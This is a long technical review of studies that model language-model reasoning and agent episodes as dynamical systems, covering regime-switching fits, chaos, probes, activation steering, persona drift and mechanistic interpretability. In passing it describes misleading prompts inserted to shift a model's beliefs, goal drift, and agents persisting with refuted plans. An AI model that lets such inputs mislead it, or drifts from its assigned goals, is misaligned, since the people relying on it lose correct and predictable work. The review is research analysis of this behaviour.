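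A single linear rule provides most of this predictive power. Adding switching between regimes raised R² by 0.06 to 0.12 for base models and by 0.04 to 0.06 for tuned ones. The base model gained more in all six comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500. If training for reasoning had created the switching structure, one would expect the tuned models to gain more.

The switching model assumes that the current regime alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Harrasse and colleagues tested this with the Chapman-Kolmogorov relation. If the assumption holds, the table of two-step switching probabilities should equal T × T, where T is the one-step table.

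Suppose there are two regimes and each continues to the next sentence with probability 0.8. The system should then be in the same regime two sentences later with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If each regime instead always lasted exactly five sentences, the one-step probability would still be 0.8, but the two-step probability would be 0.6. The test would detect that the chance of switching depends on how long the system has been in a regime.

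The tuned models violated the relation much less than sequences with their regimes shuffled, while results for the base models were more mixed. The comparison with shuffled sequences is weak because it can show that order matters, but not that one step of memory is enough. One step of memory also had a better BIC than two in most runs of tuned models. But with five regimes, a second step raises the number of free switching probabilities from 20 to 100, so the simpler model would have the better BIC without a lot of data.

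Even a perfect result would apply only to the regime labels. The switching model also assumes that the current embedding and regime are enough to predict the next embedding, which is doubtful because attention can use any earlier token.

The researchers also used shuffling as a control for the whole analysis. When they put the sentences of each trace in random order, the average stay in a regime fell from 6.1 sentences to 2.1 for the tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The advantage of using regimes over a single linear rule became negative in every reported setting. These results rule out the possibility that the regimes are just clusters of similar sentences, regardless of order. They don't rule out slow drift; doing so would require a comparison with artificial traces as smooth as the real ones.

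### Changing the labels and changing the network

To show that the regimes matter, Harrasse and colleagues randomly reassigned the fitted rules to different regimes, which made predictions much worse. They call this reassignment a causal intervention, but it changes only the fitted model, not the language model.

The two-attractor example would pass the same test even though it has no regimes. Near x = 2, its approximate rule is x(t+1) = 0.67x(t) + 0.66, which correctly predicts that x stays at 2. The rule for the region near zero, x(t+1) = 1.22x(t), would instead predict 2.44. Swapping the rules makes the predictions worse only because the two linear approximations differ.

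The study's other experiment does intervene on the network. It uses the tuned model's dynamics to steer the base model. Every 20 tokens, the procedure

1. encodes the base model's current vector with the tuned model's encoder and finds the nearest regime;
2. looks up the most likely next regime in the tuned model's table;
3. calculates how the predicted next state would change if that regime were almost certain;
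4. converts the change into a push on the residual stream.

The researchers tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60% of 50 such problems from GSM8K at least once in eight new attempts, and the Llama model solved 46% of 30. The lowest of the six reported results was 22%.

Some of this improvement would probably have occurred without steering. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. In eight new attempts, it would succeed at least once 57% of the time. The unsteered model scores zero because of how Harrasse and colleagues chose the problems, and they don't report new unsteered attempts. They also don't report results for steering in a random direction, which could help just by making the attempts more varied.

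The procedure doesn't test the equations closely either. Regimes usually persist, so the most likely next regime is normally the current one, and the push mostly steers the base model toward the regime it is already in. The procedure also rescales every push to a length that depends only on the current vector, which discards the size the equations predicted. If steering helps, the fitted model has found a useful direction, but its equations could still be wrong about how far or how fast the state moves.

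The fitted model also helped to choose between attempts. PrefixGuard, the study's pruning method, starts four answers, stops each a quarter of the way through its token budget, and keeps the one with the best score. The score penalises time spent in regimes that had often led to wrong answers. PrefixGuard then finishes that answer, generates some restarts, and selects a final answer. It was more accurate than self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points.

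If gains and losses were equally likely and the settings were independent, at least 11 gains in 12 settings would occur only 0.3% of the time. The settings aren't independent, because they share models and benchmarks, and only three of the gains exceed the standard deviations of both scores. Still, the consistent direction suggests that the scoring is useful. The gains can't be attributed specifically to the switching dynamics, because the score combines several ingredients, including one from CEBRA alone.

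### A stochastic model with four regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, had already fitted a switching model to sentences. They used final-layer vectors from eight models and reduced them to 40 principal components, which kept about half the variance. In regime k, the vector follows

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_k Vᵀh(t) + b_k) + noise

where Vᵀ projects the vector onto the 40 components and V maps the predicted change back. BIC and a similar criterion suggested four regimes. The researchers interpret these as phases such as breaking down a problem, putting an answer together or getting stuck, but they did not test the interpretation by intervening.

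On held-out traces, the switching model had an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule. Part of the difference comes from the projection. In a separate comparison, one rule in the same 40 dimensions had an R² of 0.58 and four rules had 0.74.

These figures may also depend on how the researchers inferred the regimes. Their formula uses only past vectors, but they say they calculated the regime probabilities with a forward-backward procedure, which normally also uses later vectors. Using later data can improve a model's fit without improving its forecasts. For example, if each value is an independent draw from a normal distribution, selecting the closer of two fixed predictions once the value is known can explain 64% of the variation, even though none of it can be forecast. Harrasse and colleagues also inferred regimes from whole traces, but this probably didn't inflate their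 gains much, since the gains became negative on shuffled data.

The main dataset has about 9,800 traces and 40,000 steps between sentences. That is about four steps per trace, too few to show whether a regime lasts. The rules also varied between language models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B's traces on GSM8K scored 0.73 on that benchmark and 0.65 on another, but 0.48 on traces from Mistral-7B.

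Carson and Reisizadeh's second experiment is more like an agent's episode because new text arrived during the reasoning. They collected about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences on topics such as vaccination and conspiracy theories, and inserted misleading prompts at chosen steps in some of them. After each step, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score from the probabilities of its two possible answers. In most traces, the score either stayed near 0 or jumped towards 1.

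They fitted three regimes to these traces and predicted whether the model would end up believing the claim. The predictions were right in 88% of cases for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B, while none of the simpler methods exceeded 78%. But whether and when a trace contains misleading prompts is clear from the text alone, and a predictor with only that information might do nearly as well.

Carson and Reisizadeh also ran the fitted model forward from typical starting states, adding a displacement for each misleading prompt. In a statistical test, the distribution of final belief scores was indistinguishable from the real one. This doesn't show that the model could predict which traces would end in belief. If 60% of misled traces ended in belief, a model that assigned belief to a random 60% of its simulated traces could pass the test. The displacements also came from the real misled traces,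 so the test doesn't show that the model could predict the effect of a new kind of input.

### Chaos and the choice of tokens

Individual traces may be impossible to forecast for long if small differences grow quickly. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearby states grows at first roughly as

d(t) = d(0) exp(λt)

with a positive λ, called the Lyapunov exponent. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this growth in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They made tiny changes to the numerical representation of a prompt and always took the most probable next token, so chance played no part.

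In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated rapidly. The distance did not grow smoothly and exponentially, and Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a robust Lyapunov exponent. They still consider the sensitivity a hallmark of chaos.

A threshold can produce the same sudden separation without chaos. If two rooms are at 18.999 and 19.001 degrees and their thermostats turn the heater on below 19, only the first heater turns on, and ten minutes later the rooms are about two degrees apart. Choosing the most probable token also applies a threshold. The findings show that a small difference can change the text, which is enough to limit forecasts, but they don't establish that the hidden state's dynamics are chaotic.

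The researchers also restricted how far back attention could reach. With a window of one token, the runs never separated, because nothing could carry the change forward. With very short windows, they separated almost immediately. At intermediate lengths, they produced the same tokens until the altered prompt was out of reach, so they never separated. With longer windows, they did separate, but later than with very short ones. The disturbance therefore survived in the stored context, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that a single hidden vector isn't an adequate state. They compare language models to delay systems, whose next state depends on a stretch of the past.

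They found similar separation when they compared embeddings of the model's sentences instead of its hidden states. The low-dimensional structure they had seen in the last layer during deterministic runs broke down when they sampled tokens at random. Agents often sample their tokens, so a fitted rule for an agent would have to predict probabilities rather than a single path.

### Reasoning without words

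Some models skip the written reasoning and pass a vector from one step to the next. COCONUT feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input, and CODI does something similar after learning to imitate a model that reasons in words. This is closer to a textbook dynamical system, because the same weights apply at every step and no token is chosen between steps. But earlier steps remain in the cache, so the latest vector isn't the full state.

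Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, analysed versions of both built on GPT-2-small, which took six latent steps on each of 8,792 maths problems. They describe CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. Their measure of stability was

λ(t) = log( |z(t+1) − z(t)| / |z(t) − z(t−1)| )

λ is negative when steps get shorter and positive when they get longer. It is described as a stand-in for the Lyapunov exponent, but it is computed from one path, while the exponent measures how quickly two nearby paths separate. For example, an accelerating car covers more ground each second, so its λ is positive. But two cars that start at the same time, a metre apart, and accelerate identically stay a metre apart, so their motion is not unstable.

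To test sensitivity directly, they also added noise to the inputs and measured how far the latent path moved. In versions trained with extra supervision, the relative change was larger in COCONUT than in CODI. They attribute this to COCONUT's smaller vectors, which make the same disturbance proportionally larger.

Six steps are very few for identifying an attractor. The researchers applied dynamic mode decomposition to each path separately. Each path provides only five pairs of successive 768-dimensional vectors, far too few to infer much about stability from the eigenvalues. In the principal components, the average paths for right and wrong answers almost coincided, and the main pattern varied with the step number.

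Their claim that the two methods solve problems in opposite ways is also doubtful. They write in the discussion that CODI's correct answers come from shorter paths, but they measured slightly longer paths for correct answers in both methods.

### Layers as time

Another group of studies follows a token from layer to layer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's residual stream vector at 64 points in Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted each number in the vector against its own rate of change and found that it made about 11 rotations on average. Any quantity that smoothly rises and falls makes loops in such a plot, because it moves right while rising and left while falling. More interestingly, when they shifted the vector off its normal path in the lower layers, it tended to move back.

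Their follow-up is more exact. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed every layer's Jacobian J, the matrix of its responses to small changes, in three language models. The product

P = J(31) · · · J(1) J(0)

gives the effect of a change at the first of Llama's 32 layers on the final vector. The effective rank of this product, which measures how many directions share most of the influence, was about seven out of 4,096. In the open model OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training had produced most of the narrowing.

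They also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations. This is close to the share expected by chance. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

The effective rank concerns small changes to one token's vector, so it does not show that seven variables could describe an agent. The important directions can differ from text to text, and a matrix of this size leaves out a token's influence on later tokens through its keys and values. An agent's memory of earlier turns depends on that influence.

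Layer dynamics and episode dynamics also differ in more basic ways. A forward pass applies a different rule at each layer and then stops, so it has no attractor in the usual sense. An agent's plan could persist for 50 turns whether the layers amplify or suppress small changes, because the model can reread the plan in its context.

*Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* uses layer dynamics to make a network forget a chosen category. Its method learns variables in which the transformation from input to output is linear, then edits that linear transformation. The tests used simple image and pattern classification, with no language model.

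### Sparse equations, long rollouts and text-only baselines

None of these studies reports an explicit sparse equation for a language model. The closest is a switching model, whose rules are full matrices. Carson and Reisizadeh's four rules contain 6,560 coefficients, excluding those for the noise.

Only their belief experiment includes long rollouts of about 50 steps, and it compares simulated and real runs as groups. Harrasse and colleagues report predictions one sentence ahead. The other studies measure paths or local sensitivity and don't forecast reasoning traces.

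No study compares a fitted model with a capable predictor that reads the same text. This comparison matters for written reasoning because the text seems to reveal much of what the regimes do. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label each sentence's stage of reasoning from the trace, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model a single regime contained 78% of the sentences labelled as managing uncertainty. A text model trained on the same record of right and wrong answers might therefore prune failing attempts as well as the fitted model does, without access to the internal state.

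## What has been measured in agent episodes

Studies of tool-using language-model agents have mostly measured the internal state at chosen points in an episode, without fitting a rule that predicts the next state from the current one. Existing fitted rules describe either a model's outputs or much simpler agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### What probes can read

An agent's tool calls often depend on earlier ones. In a customer-service task, it might look up a user and then pass the returned ID to a second tool to fetch an order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) looked for these dependencies in the residual stream of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as it handled requests in a simulated shop. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from the vectors at the end of two calls whether the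 first had supplied an argument to the second. They used 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 episodes and always tested the probe on an episode left out of its training.

The score below is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls | 0.792 |
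| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Residual stream | 0.869 |

Predicting from position alone achieves most of the probe's score. The labels also came from the text. A pair of calls counted as linked if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments, so a program that applied this rule to the transcript would score 1. The probe therefore shows only that a linear classifier can read some of this information from internal activity, not that internal activity predicts anything that can't be predicted from the text.

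When Sun and Kazakov swapped one ID in an episode for another valid one, the links that the probe decoded barely changed, but emptying a tool result changed them substantially. This suggests that the probe depends more on the episode's structure than on particular values, although only 32 of the 120 swaps affected an ID that a later call needed. When they copied internal activity from another episode into an earlier call, the probe's reading at a later call shifted towards the other episode, but the agent still chose the same tool. So the information carries forward to later calls, but there is no evidence yet that the agent acts on it.

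It would be more useful to follow how well an episode is going. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (*From Actions to Understanding*, 2026) estimated this by running several continuations from each step to the end of the task and averaging the final rewards. They labelled the clear cases as successful or failing, left ambiguous steps unlabelled, and trained a separate linear probe for every step and layer. Their agent was Llama-2-7B, an older model that they had fine-tuned for two text-based simulations. In ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments, the reported accuracies were 83–100% on familiar types of task and 50–100% on unfamiliar ones. In ALFWorld, a set of household chores, they were 60–95%.

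The ALFWorld accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases per step. With 20 cases, a probe whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the changes in accuracy between steps mean little. Training a separate probe for each step also leaves open whether "success" is the same direction in the residual stream at step 3 and at step 7. Applying the step-3 probe at step 7 would be an easy check. The answer matters because a rule for the next state needs variables that mean the same thing throughout the episode.

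Kaur and colleagues also pushed the state towards success once, at step 3 of ScienceWorld tasks. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% from choosing the best of several attempts.

### How far feedback moves the state

Du and colleagues come closer to measuring dynamics with their readings before and after each tool result. After scaling all vectors to about the same length, they define the update in turn t as

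u(t) = h(just before response t) − h(end of response t−1)

To see how much of this move persists while the agent writes, they take the state h(X) at a later token X of the response and compute

C = [h(X) − h(end of response t−1)] · u(t) / |u(t)|²

C is 1 if the full displacement along u(t) remains and 0 if none does. A negative value means the state has moved past its starting point in the opposite direction.

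Du and colleagues measured retention in three open-weight models with 148 layers in total. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, retention was lower at the end of a response than at its start in 147 layers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the agents answered with tools, it was lower at the end in 144 layers.

Retention does not decline steadily within a response, although the drop looks like feedback fading as the agent writes. In the layers examined token by token on Terminal-Bench, retention at the final token was 0.13 to 0.16 below its average over the last twentieth of the response, so part of the drop is specific to that token. On Humanity's Last Exam, retention in Gemma-4-31B fell in the middle of a response and then recovered to 0.39.

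The update also includes a change from ordinary text to formatting, because a response ends with an ordinary word or symbol and the token just before the next response belongs to the formatting that separates messages. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the update doesn't isolate the effect of the tool result. The next response consists of ordinary tokens again, so C could fall even if the tool result were empty. Replaying the episodes with empty tool results would show how much of the measured update, and of its decay, comes from the formatting.

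Another limitation is that the three open models only read transcripts of episodes produced by GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, so the measurements describe how they process another agent's history. The three models also responded to the transcripts in similar ways. On Terminal-Bench, a measure of how closely successive updates point in the same direction had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between models, after differences between tasks were removed. This agreement suggests that the text determines much of the pattern.

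REVEAL then uses these measurements to steer an agent. It pairs similar moments from successful and failed runs of tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved only some of the time, and keeps the pairs that differ most in retention and in the agreement between successive updates. It averages the differences in how the open model's state moves during the response across these pairs to get one steering direction. REVEAL adds this direction to the residual stream just before every response, without changing the model's weights.

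| Model | Tasks solved without steering | With a direction based only on outcomes | With REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 (33.7%) | 32 (36.0%) | 35 (39.3%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 (20.2%) | 22 (24.7%) | 23 (25.8%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 (3.4%) | 6 (6.7%) | 9 (10.1%) |

Since the agents sample their tokens at random, a gain of five tasks in 89 could easily be chance. But all three models also improved on Humanity's Last Exam, by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points on 500 questions. Steering also shortened Qwen3.6-27B's average Terminal-Bench episode from 23 turns to 14 and cut the input it processed per task from 595,000 tokens to 144,000.

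The Terminal-Bench direction came from 33 of the evaluation tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks. The comparison also lacks a random direction of the same length as a control. REVEAL has no model of the dynamics, so even a gain on new tasks would not validate one. It adds the same vector at every turn, whatever the agent's state, and does not predict the next state.

### Layer use as the context grows

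Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, asked whether agents use more of their layers later in an episode. They examined models from three families on research, coding and spreadsheet-like tasks. In their main experiment, they skipped one layer and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. The effects were mostly local at the first turn but had spread through most of the network by the fourth. They conclude that agents use deeper layers as the reasoning becomes more complex.

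The context also grows with every turn, and the study describes no control for its length. The measure takes the largest change over token positions, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of positions. If the changes at different positions were independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1, the expected maximum would be 0.75 over 1,000 tokens and 1.05 over 20,000, with no change in the network. Padding the first turn to the length of the fourth would test this explanation.

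Cui and Luo also estimated the depth at which a model's output settles, which in the Qwen models was after more than 90% of the layers. They report these estimates by task type, not by turn, so the estimates don't show whether depth increases during an episode. The study measures how layers affect one another within a forward pass and repeats the measurement at several turns, but it doesn't fit a rule for how the model's state changes from layer to layer or from turn to turn.

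### Drift over long conversations

Drift seems a natural candidate for a fitted rule because it happens gradually over many turns. One form is persona drift, in which a model moves away from its assigned or usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked it in Qwen 3 32B by projecting the model's internal activity onto a direction associated with its usual assistant character. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Qwen drifted only slightly when the subject was coding or writing, and most when it was therapy or philosophy.

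These curves show the average position at each turn, but not how one position leads to the next. The same curves could come from either a model that drifts by itself or one that follows an increasingly personal conversation. A rule for the dynamics would have to predict the next position from the current one and the user's latest message, and do so more accurately than a prediction from the message alone.

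The literature contains at least two explanations that call for different models of the dynamics. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on the mode that its training reinforced most. If so, conversations that start with different characters should end up in the same place. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the attention decay hypothesis, that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, 300-token instructions would receive 30% of it in a 1,000-token context and 1% in a 30,000-token context. Drift would then depend on the length of the text, and modeling it would not require an internal variable that changes according to its own rule.

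Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, did fit a rule from turn to turn, though to outputs. They asked models to keep rewriting a passage under fixed constraints while later messages pushed for a conflicting style. At each turn, they measured the divergence D between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. They then fitted

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b D(t) + noise

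The value of b was negative in every case. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium, so that drift levels off.

But b would also be negative if there were no dynamics at all. Moving D(t) to the right-hand side gives

D(t+1) = a + (1 + b) D(t) + noise

so the share of the current divergence that carries over to the next turn is 1 + b. If every turn's divergence is an independent random draw, nothing carries over and b is −1. The line then explains half the variation in the changes, because each change is the difference between two equally variable draws and D(t) is one of them. Without reminders of the constraints, b was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the line explained 49% of the variation for both. These results are almost exactly what independent draws would produce.

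The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a b of −1.43, and −2.44 with added reminders. The second value implies that any deviation from equilibrium changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn, so the system would not settle. This value is probably due to chance in a small sample, because each line seems to be fitted to only seven points. A conversation of eight turns has seven transitions, and all the reported rank correlations are values that exactly seven points can produce.

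The experiment suggests that divergence didn't build up quickly over eight turns, but a slow drift hidden by large fluctuations would look much the same. In a more realistic test, where language models played customers dealing with a tool-using agent, reminders reduced divergence by 6–12% and raised another model's ratings of how well the simulated customers kept to their goals from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. As in the goal-drift experiments of Menon and colleagues, these measurements concern what the models wrote, and their internal states might follow a different rule.

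### Reinforcement-learning agents

Identification has gone further with agents that learn from rewards to control a simulated body or play a game. Many of them use a recurrent network, whose hidden vector has a fixed size and is the agent's whole memory. Their inputs are usually already numbers, and episodes take little compute to run.

The basic tool is an extension of dynamic mode decomposition, which *Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (2014) introduced. It fits

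x(t+1) ≈ A x(t) + B u(t)

Because B accounts for the effect of the recorded inputs, A doesn't have to absorb it.

Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, applied InputDSA to 100 agents that made simulated bodies hop, walk or swim. Each agent had a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed connections, and training changed only how the agent used the reservoir's activity. The state x was this activity. The input u combined the current observation with the previous action and reward, so the fitted model received a complete record of what had entered the network. Few studies of language-model agents have a nearly as complete record of inputs.

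InputDSA compares two fitted rules by rotating one system's coordinates to match the other's as closely as possible and measuring the difference that remains. By this measure, the ten most successful agents had similar rules, while the rules of the ten least successful differed widely from one another. Researchers at the Kempner Institute had found the same pattern in recurrent networks that they trained by reinforcement learning.

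Mai and Clarke conclude that success forces agents to converge on similar dynamics. Another explanation is that successful agents behave alike. A body that walks well repeats the same movements, so its network receives similar inputs and visits similar states. Because the networks are nonlinear, the linear rule that fits them best depends on which states they visit. Feeding all 100 networks the same recorded inputs would separate the two explanations. The study also trained each reservoir only once, so luck may account for some of the differences in performance.

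The choice of fitting method matters too. In InputDSA's tests on simulated systems with 20 variables, only two of them recorded, the basic method barely separated the systems by how they responded to inputs, scoring 0.19 where 1 is perfect separation. A subspace method, which allows for unrecorded variables, scored 0.83. But when Mai and Clarke tried a subspace method on their reservoirs, it became numerically unstable and produced distances above a million, so they used the basic one. Anyone who records a few components of a language model's activity could face both problems.

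In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, Redman (2026) fitted similar models to behaviour instead of network activity. In one task, x was the current and recent positions and speeds of a cart and the pole balanced on it, and u was the agent's action. For one training method, the reward averaged over 25 independently trained agents hardly changed during the first 1,000 rounds of training, then rose sharply by round 1,600. The fitted models gave an early sign of this progress. Towards the end of the first 1,000 rounds, the largest eigenvalue of A, on average, moved closer to 1, and the actions could influence more of the model's state.

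The pole's physics stayed the same throughout training, so a perfect model would have had the same A and B at every stage. The fitted matrices changed because the agents visited different states as they trained, and perhaps also because their actions became more closely tied to the state. The same causes could explain any difference in a language-model agent's eigenvalues between successful and failed episodes.

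In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) used tools from neuroscience to study recurrent agents that searched for food and water on a 96 × 96 grid while avoiding predators. The agents first explored in loops from their starting point, then moved mostly between food patches they had found. A regression model showed that they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches that had supplied more food. A decoder given the network's hidden state predicted an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy, which the researchers take as a strong sign of planning.

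An agent with regular habits would also have a predictable future, so the decoder should be compared with a forecast from the agent's recent path. The researchers also trained the network to track its own position, which makes position easier to decode. Their models predict choices, positions and the activity of single units, but not the next hidden state from the current one.

### How many episodes a switching model needs

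For language-model agents, the amount of data is an immediate obstacle. Suppose an analyst reduces the residual stream to ten variables and fits a switching linear model with five regimes:

| Part of the model | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Five 10 × 10 matrices | 500 |
| Five constant vectors | 50 |
| Five noise covariances | 275 |
| Switching probabilities | 20 |
| Probabilities of the starting regime | 4 |
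| Total | 849 |

An episode of 40 turns supplies 39 transitions, or 390 numbers, which is too few to determine the model. Three episodes supply more numbers than the model has parameters, but still far too few to estimate a rare regime. A regime active in 5% of turns provides about two examples per episode. Each variable has 11 coefficients in that regime, and a common rule of thumb is ten observations per coefficient, so estimating them would take nearly 60 episodes.

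This model does not yet include tool results. Adding them as ten input variables adds 500 coefficients and raises the number of episodes needed for the rare regime to about 110. If the state and the inputs can also affect when the regime switches, the model needs at least 80 more parameters, which are the hardest to estimate because switches are infrequent. If regimes last eight turns on average, an episode has about five switches, or one into each regime. Observing ten switches for each of the 20 weights that govern entry into a regime would therefore take about 200 episodes.

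Real episodes may be shorter than 40 turns. The unsteered Qwen3.6-27B averaged 23 turns on Terminal-Bench, which would raise the number of episodes needed from 200 to about 350. Repeated runs of one task also add less information than runs of different tasks. A serious study would therefore need several hundred episodes for fitting, spread over many tasks, and a few hundred more for testing. At 595,000 input tokens per episode, 1,000 episodes would require about 600 million input tokens, but many of these are repeats that caching can avoid reprocessing.

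### A study that could test a fitted rule

Researchers should record the state at the same kind of token every time, so that changes in formatting don't look like changes in the agent. Two suitable points are the marker that ends each response and the last token before the next response begins. The tool result falls between the first point and the second, and the agent's own writing falls between the second point and the next end marker. Fitting these two intervals separately would show whether a variable changes when the tool result arrives or while the agent reasons about it. The recordings should cover several layers.

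The record of an agent's inputs should include simple features of each tool result, such as its length, and a short numerical summary of its meaning. A separate text model should compute the summary, because the agent's own representation of the result already reflects the agent's state. The record should also include user messages and compactions. The agent's responses belong in it because their randomly sampled tokens become input to later turns.

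Each episode must go entirely into the training set or the test set, and all runs of the same task should stay in the same set. The split has to come before the reduction to ten variables, because the directions used for the reduction could easily fit the test episodes. In Qwen3-32B, whose residual stream has 5,120 numbers, ten directions contain 51,200 numbers.

A model fitted to command-line and customer-service tasks should be tested in a third environment, such as web browsing, without any refitting. If its predictions get worse, the analyst could keep A fixed and refit B, since new tools return new kinds of results. If that restores the predictions, A, the internal part of the rule, has transferred. If A also needs refitting, the rule describes a type of task more than it describes the agent.

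A rollout test should start the model from the state at turn 10 and have it predict the next 20 turns, using its own earlier predictions and the recorded tool results. The model should be more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last state, a single linear rule, and a memoryless model given the same tool results. For practical outcomes such as failure, the text-only baseline matters most. Restarting the agent many times from the same turn would also show whether the model predicts the spread of the agent's next states. Kaur and colleagues already generate continuations of this kind to estimate rewards.

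Researchers could test the method on an agent whose dynamics they have chosen before trusting it on an ordinary one. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent an external emotional state that followed fixed equations, with momentum in only some versions. Using the method, an analyst who saw only the agent's text and internal activity should be able to tell these versions apart and estimate their decay rates.

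*Interventions.* Researchers should write down the predicted size and duration of each effect before they intervene. They could push the state once along a slow direction, at several strengths, and compare the results with pushes of the same size in random directions. If the push is one standard deviation, 0.59 standard deviations should remain after five turns with a decay factor of 0.9 per turn, or 0.03 with a factor of 0.5, as in the suspicion example. With 64 pushed and 64 unpushed copies of an episode, the standard error is about 0.18, which is small enough to distinguish the two. Replacing tool results would test B in a similar way.

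The results would depend on how the scaffold handles the context. If it recomputes the key-value cache from the text at the next turn, it erases the push, and only the text the agent wrote under the push can carry the effect forward. If it keeps the altered cache, the push can still affect later tokens directly. Running both versions would show how much of the effect persists through the cache and how much through the text.

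## Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the internal features and circuits that produce it. Its researchers record the same internal activity that system identification uses, but they usually study a single answer to find which parts of the network produced it. System identification is used to find a rule that relates the internal activity at one moment to the activity at the next.

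### Features, circuits, probes and patching

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for something recognisable, such as "this text is in French". Single numbers in the residual stream rarely have such a clear meaning, because a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by writing each vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

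where the d's are learned directions, b is a constant vector, and only a few of the f's differ from zero for any one token. SINDy also relies on sparsity, but there the rule has few terms, while here the description of each moment does.

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a recognisable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. The components are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

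A probe can show that some information is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its activations, then runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, replacing one activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carries the information that determines the answer. In another version, the researcher adds random noise to part of the prompt and restores the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the original answer.

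### How the two approaches differ

| | Mechanistic interpretability | System identification |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Which parts of the model produce a behaviour, and what they compute | How a few variables change from one step to the next |
| What researchers record | Many components at many token positions, often for a few hundred prompts | A few vectors per turn and all the inputs, for hundreds of episodes |
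| How they test a claim | Change a component or feature and see whether the output changes | Forecast new episodes, then compare the effect of an intervention with the predicted effect |
| What costs most | Rerunning the model for every patch, or training a sparse autoencoder | Running enough long episodes |
| How it fails | It misses causes spread over many parts, or finds information that the model doesn't use | It predicts well with the wrong rule |

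Patching takes a lot of compute when an agent's prompts are long. Testing every position in every layer of a 28-layer model takes 280,000 runs for one prompt of 10,000 tokens, though gradient-based approximations need only a few. Researchers can still do useful work with little hardware; Aghzal and colleagues ran their whole web-agent study on a single graphics processor.

An equation can describe an agent's behavior accurately without identifying the mechanism behind it. For example, two agents' commitment to a plan might follow the same equation, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t). In one agent, this might happen because an attention head attends to the plan in the transcript every turn. The other might carry the commitment forward through vectors in its key-value cache, and would keep it even if someone deleted the plan from the visible text. Switching off the head would distinguish the two. But a complete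 map of the components active in one turn wouldn't show whether the commitment will last another ten turns.

### The case that agents need new tools

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, divides agent failures into two kinds. A surface-level failure is a local slip, such as a malformed argument or a wrong fact, and researchers can study it within a single forward pass. A trajectory-level failure, such as goal drift or persisting with a refuted plan, develops over several turns. Each output may look sensible, and the agent has already chosen the wrong plan before the error appears in a token.

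They argue that the standard tools rest on three assumptions, all of which fail for agents:

- *Localizability.* A few components and token positions account for the behaviour. An agent's decision may draw on the task, the current page and many past actions at once.
- *Stationarity.* Researchers can compare two runs that differ in one controlled way. An agent's context and environment change after every action, so two steps rarely offer a fair comparison.
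- *A closed system.* The causes lie inside the model. For an agent, the same internal computation can succeed or fail depending on the state of the environment.

### The web agent that invented page elements

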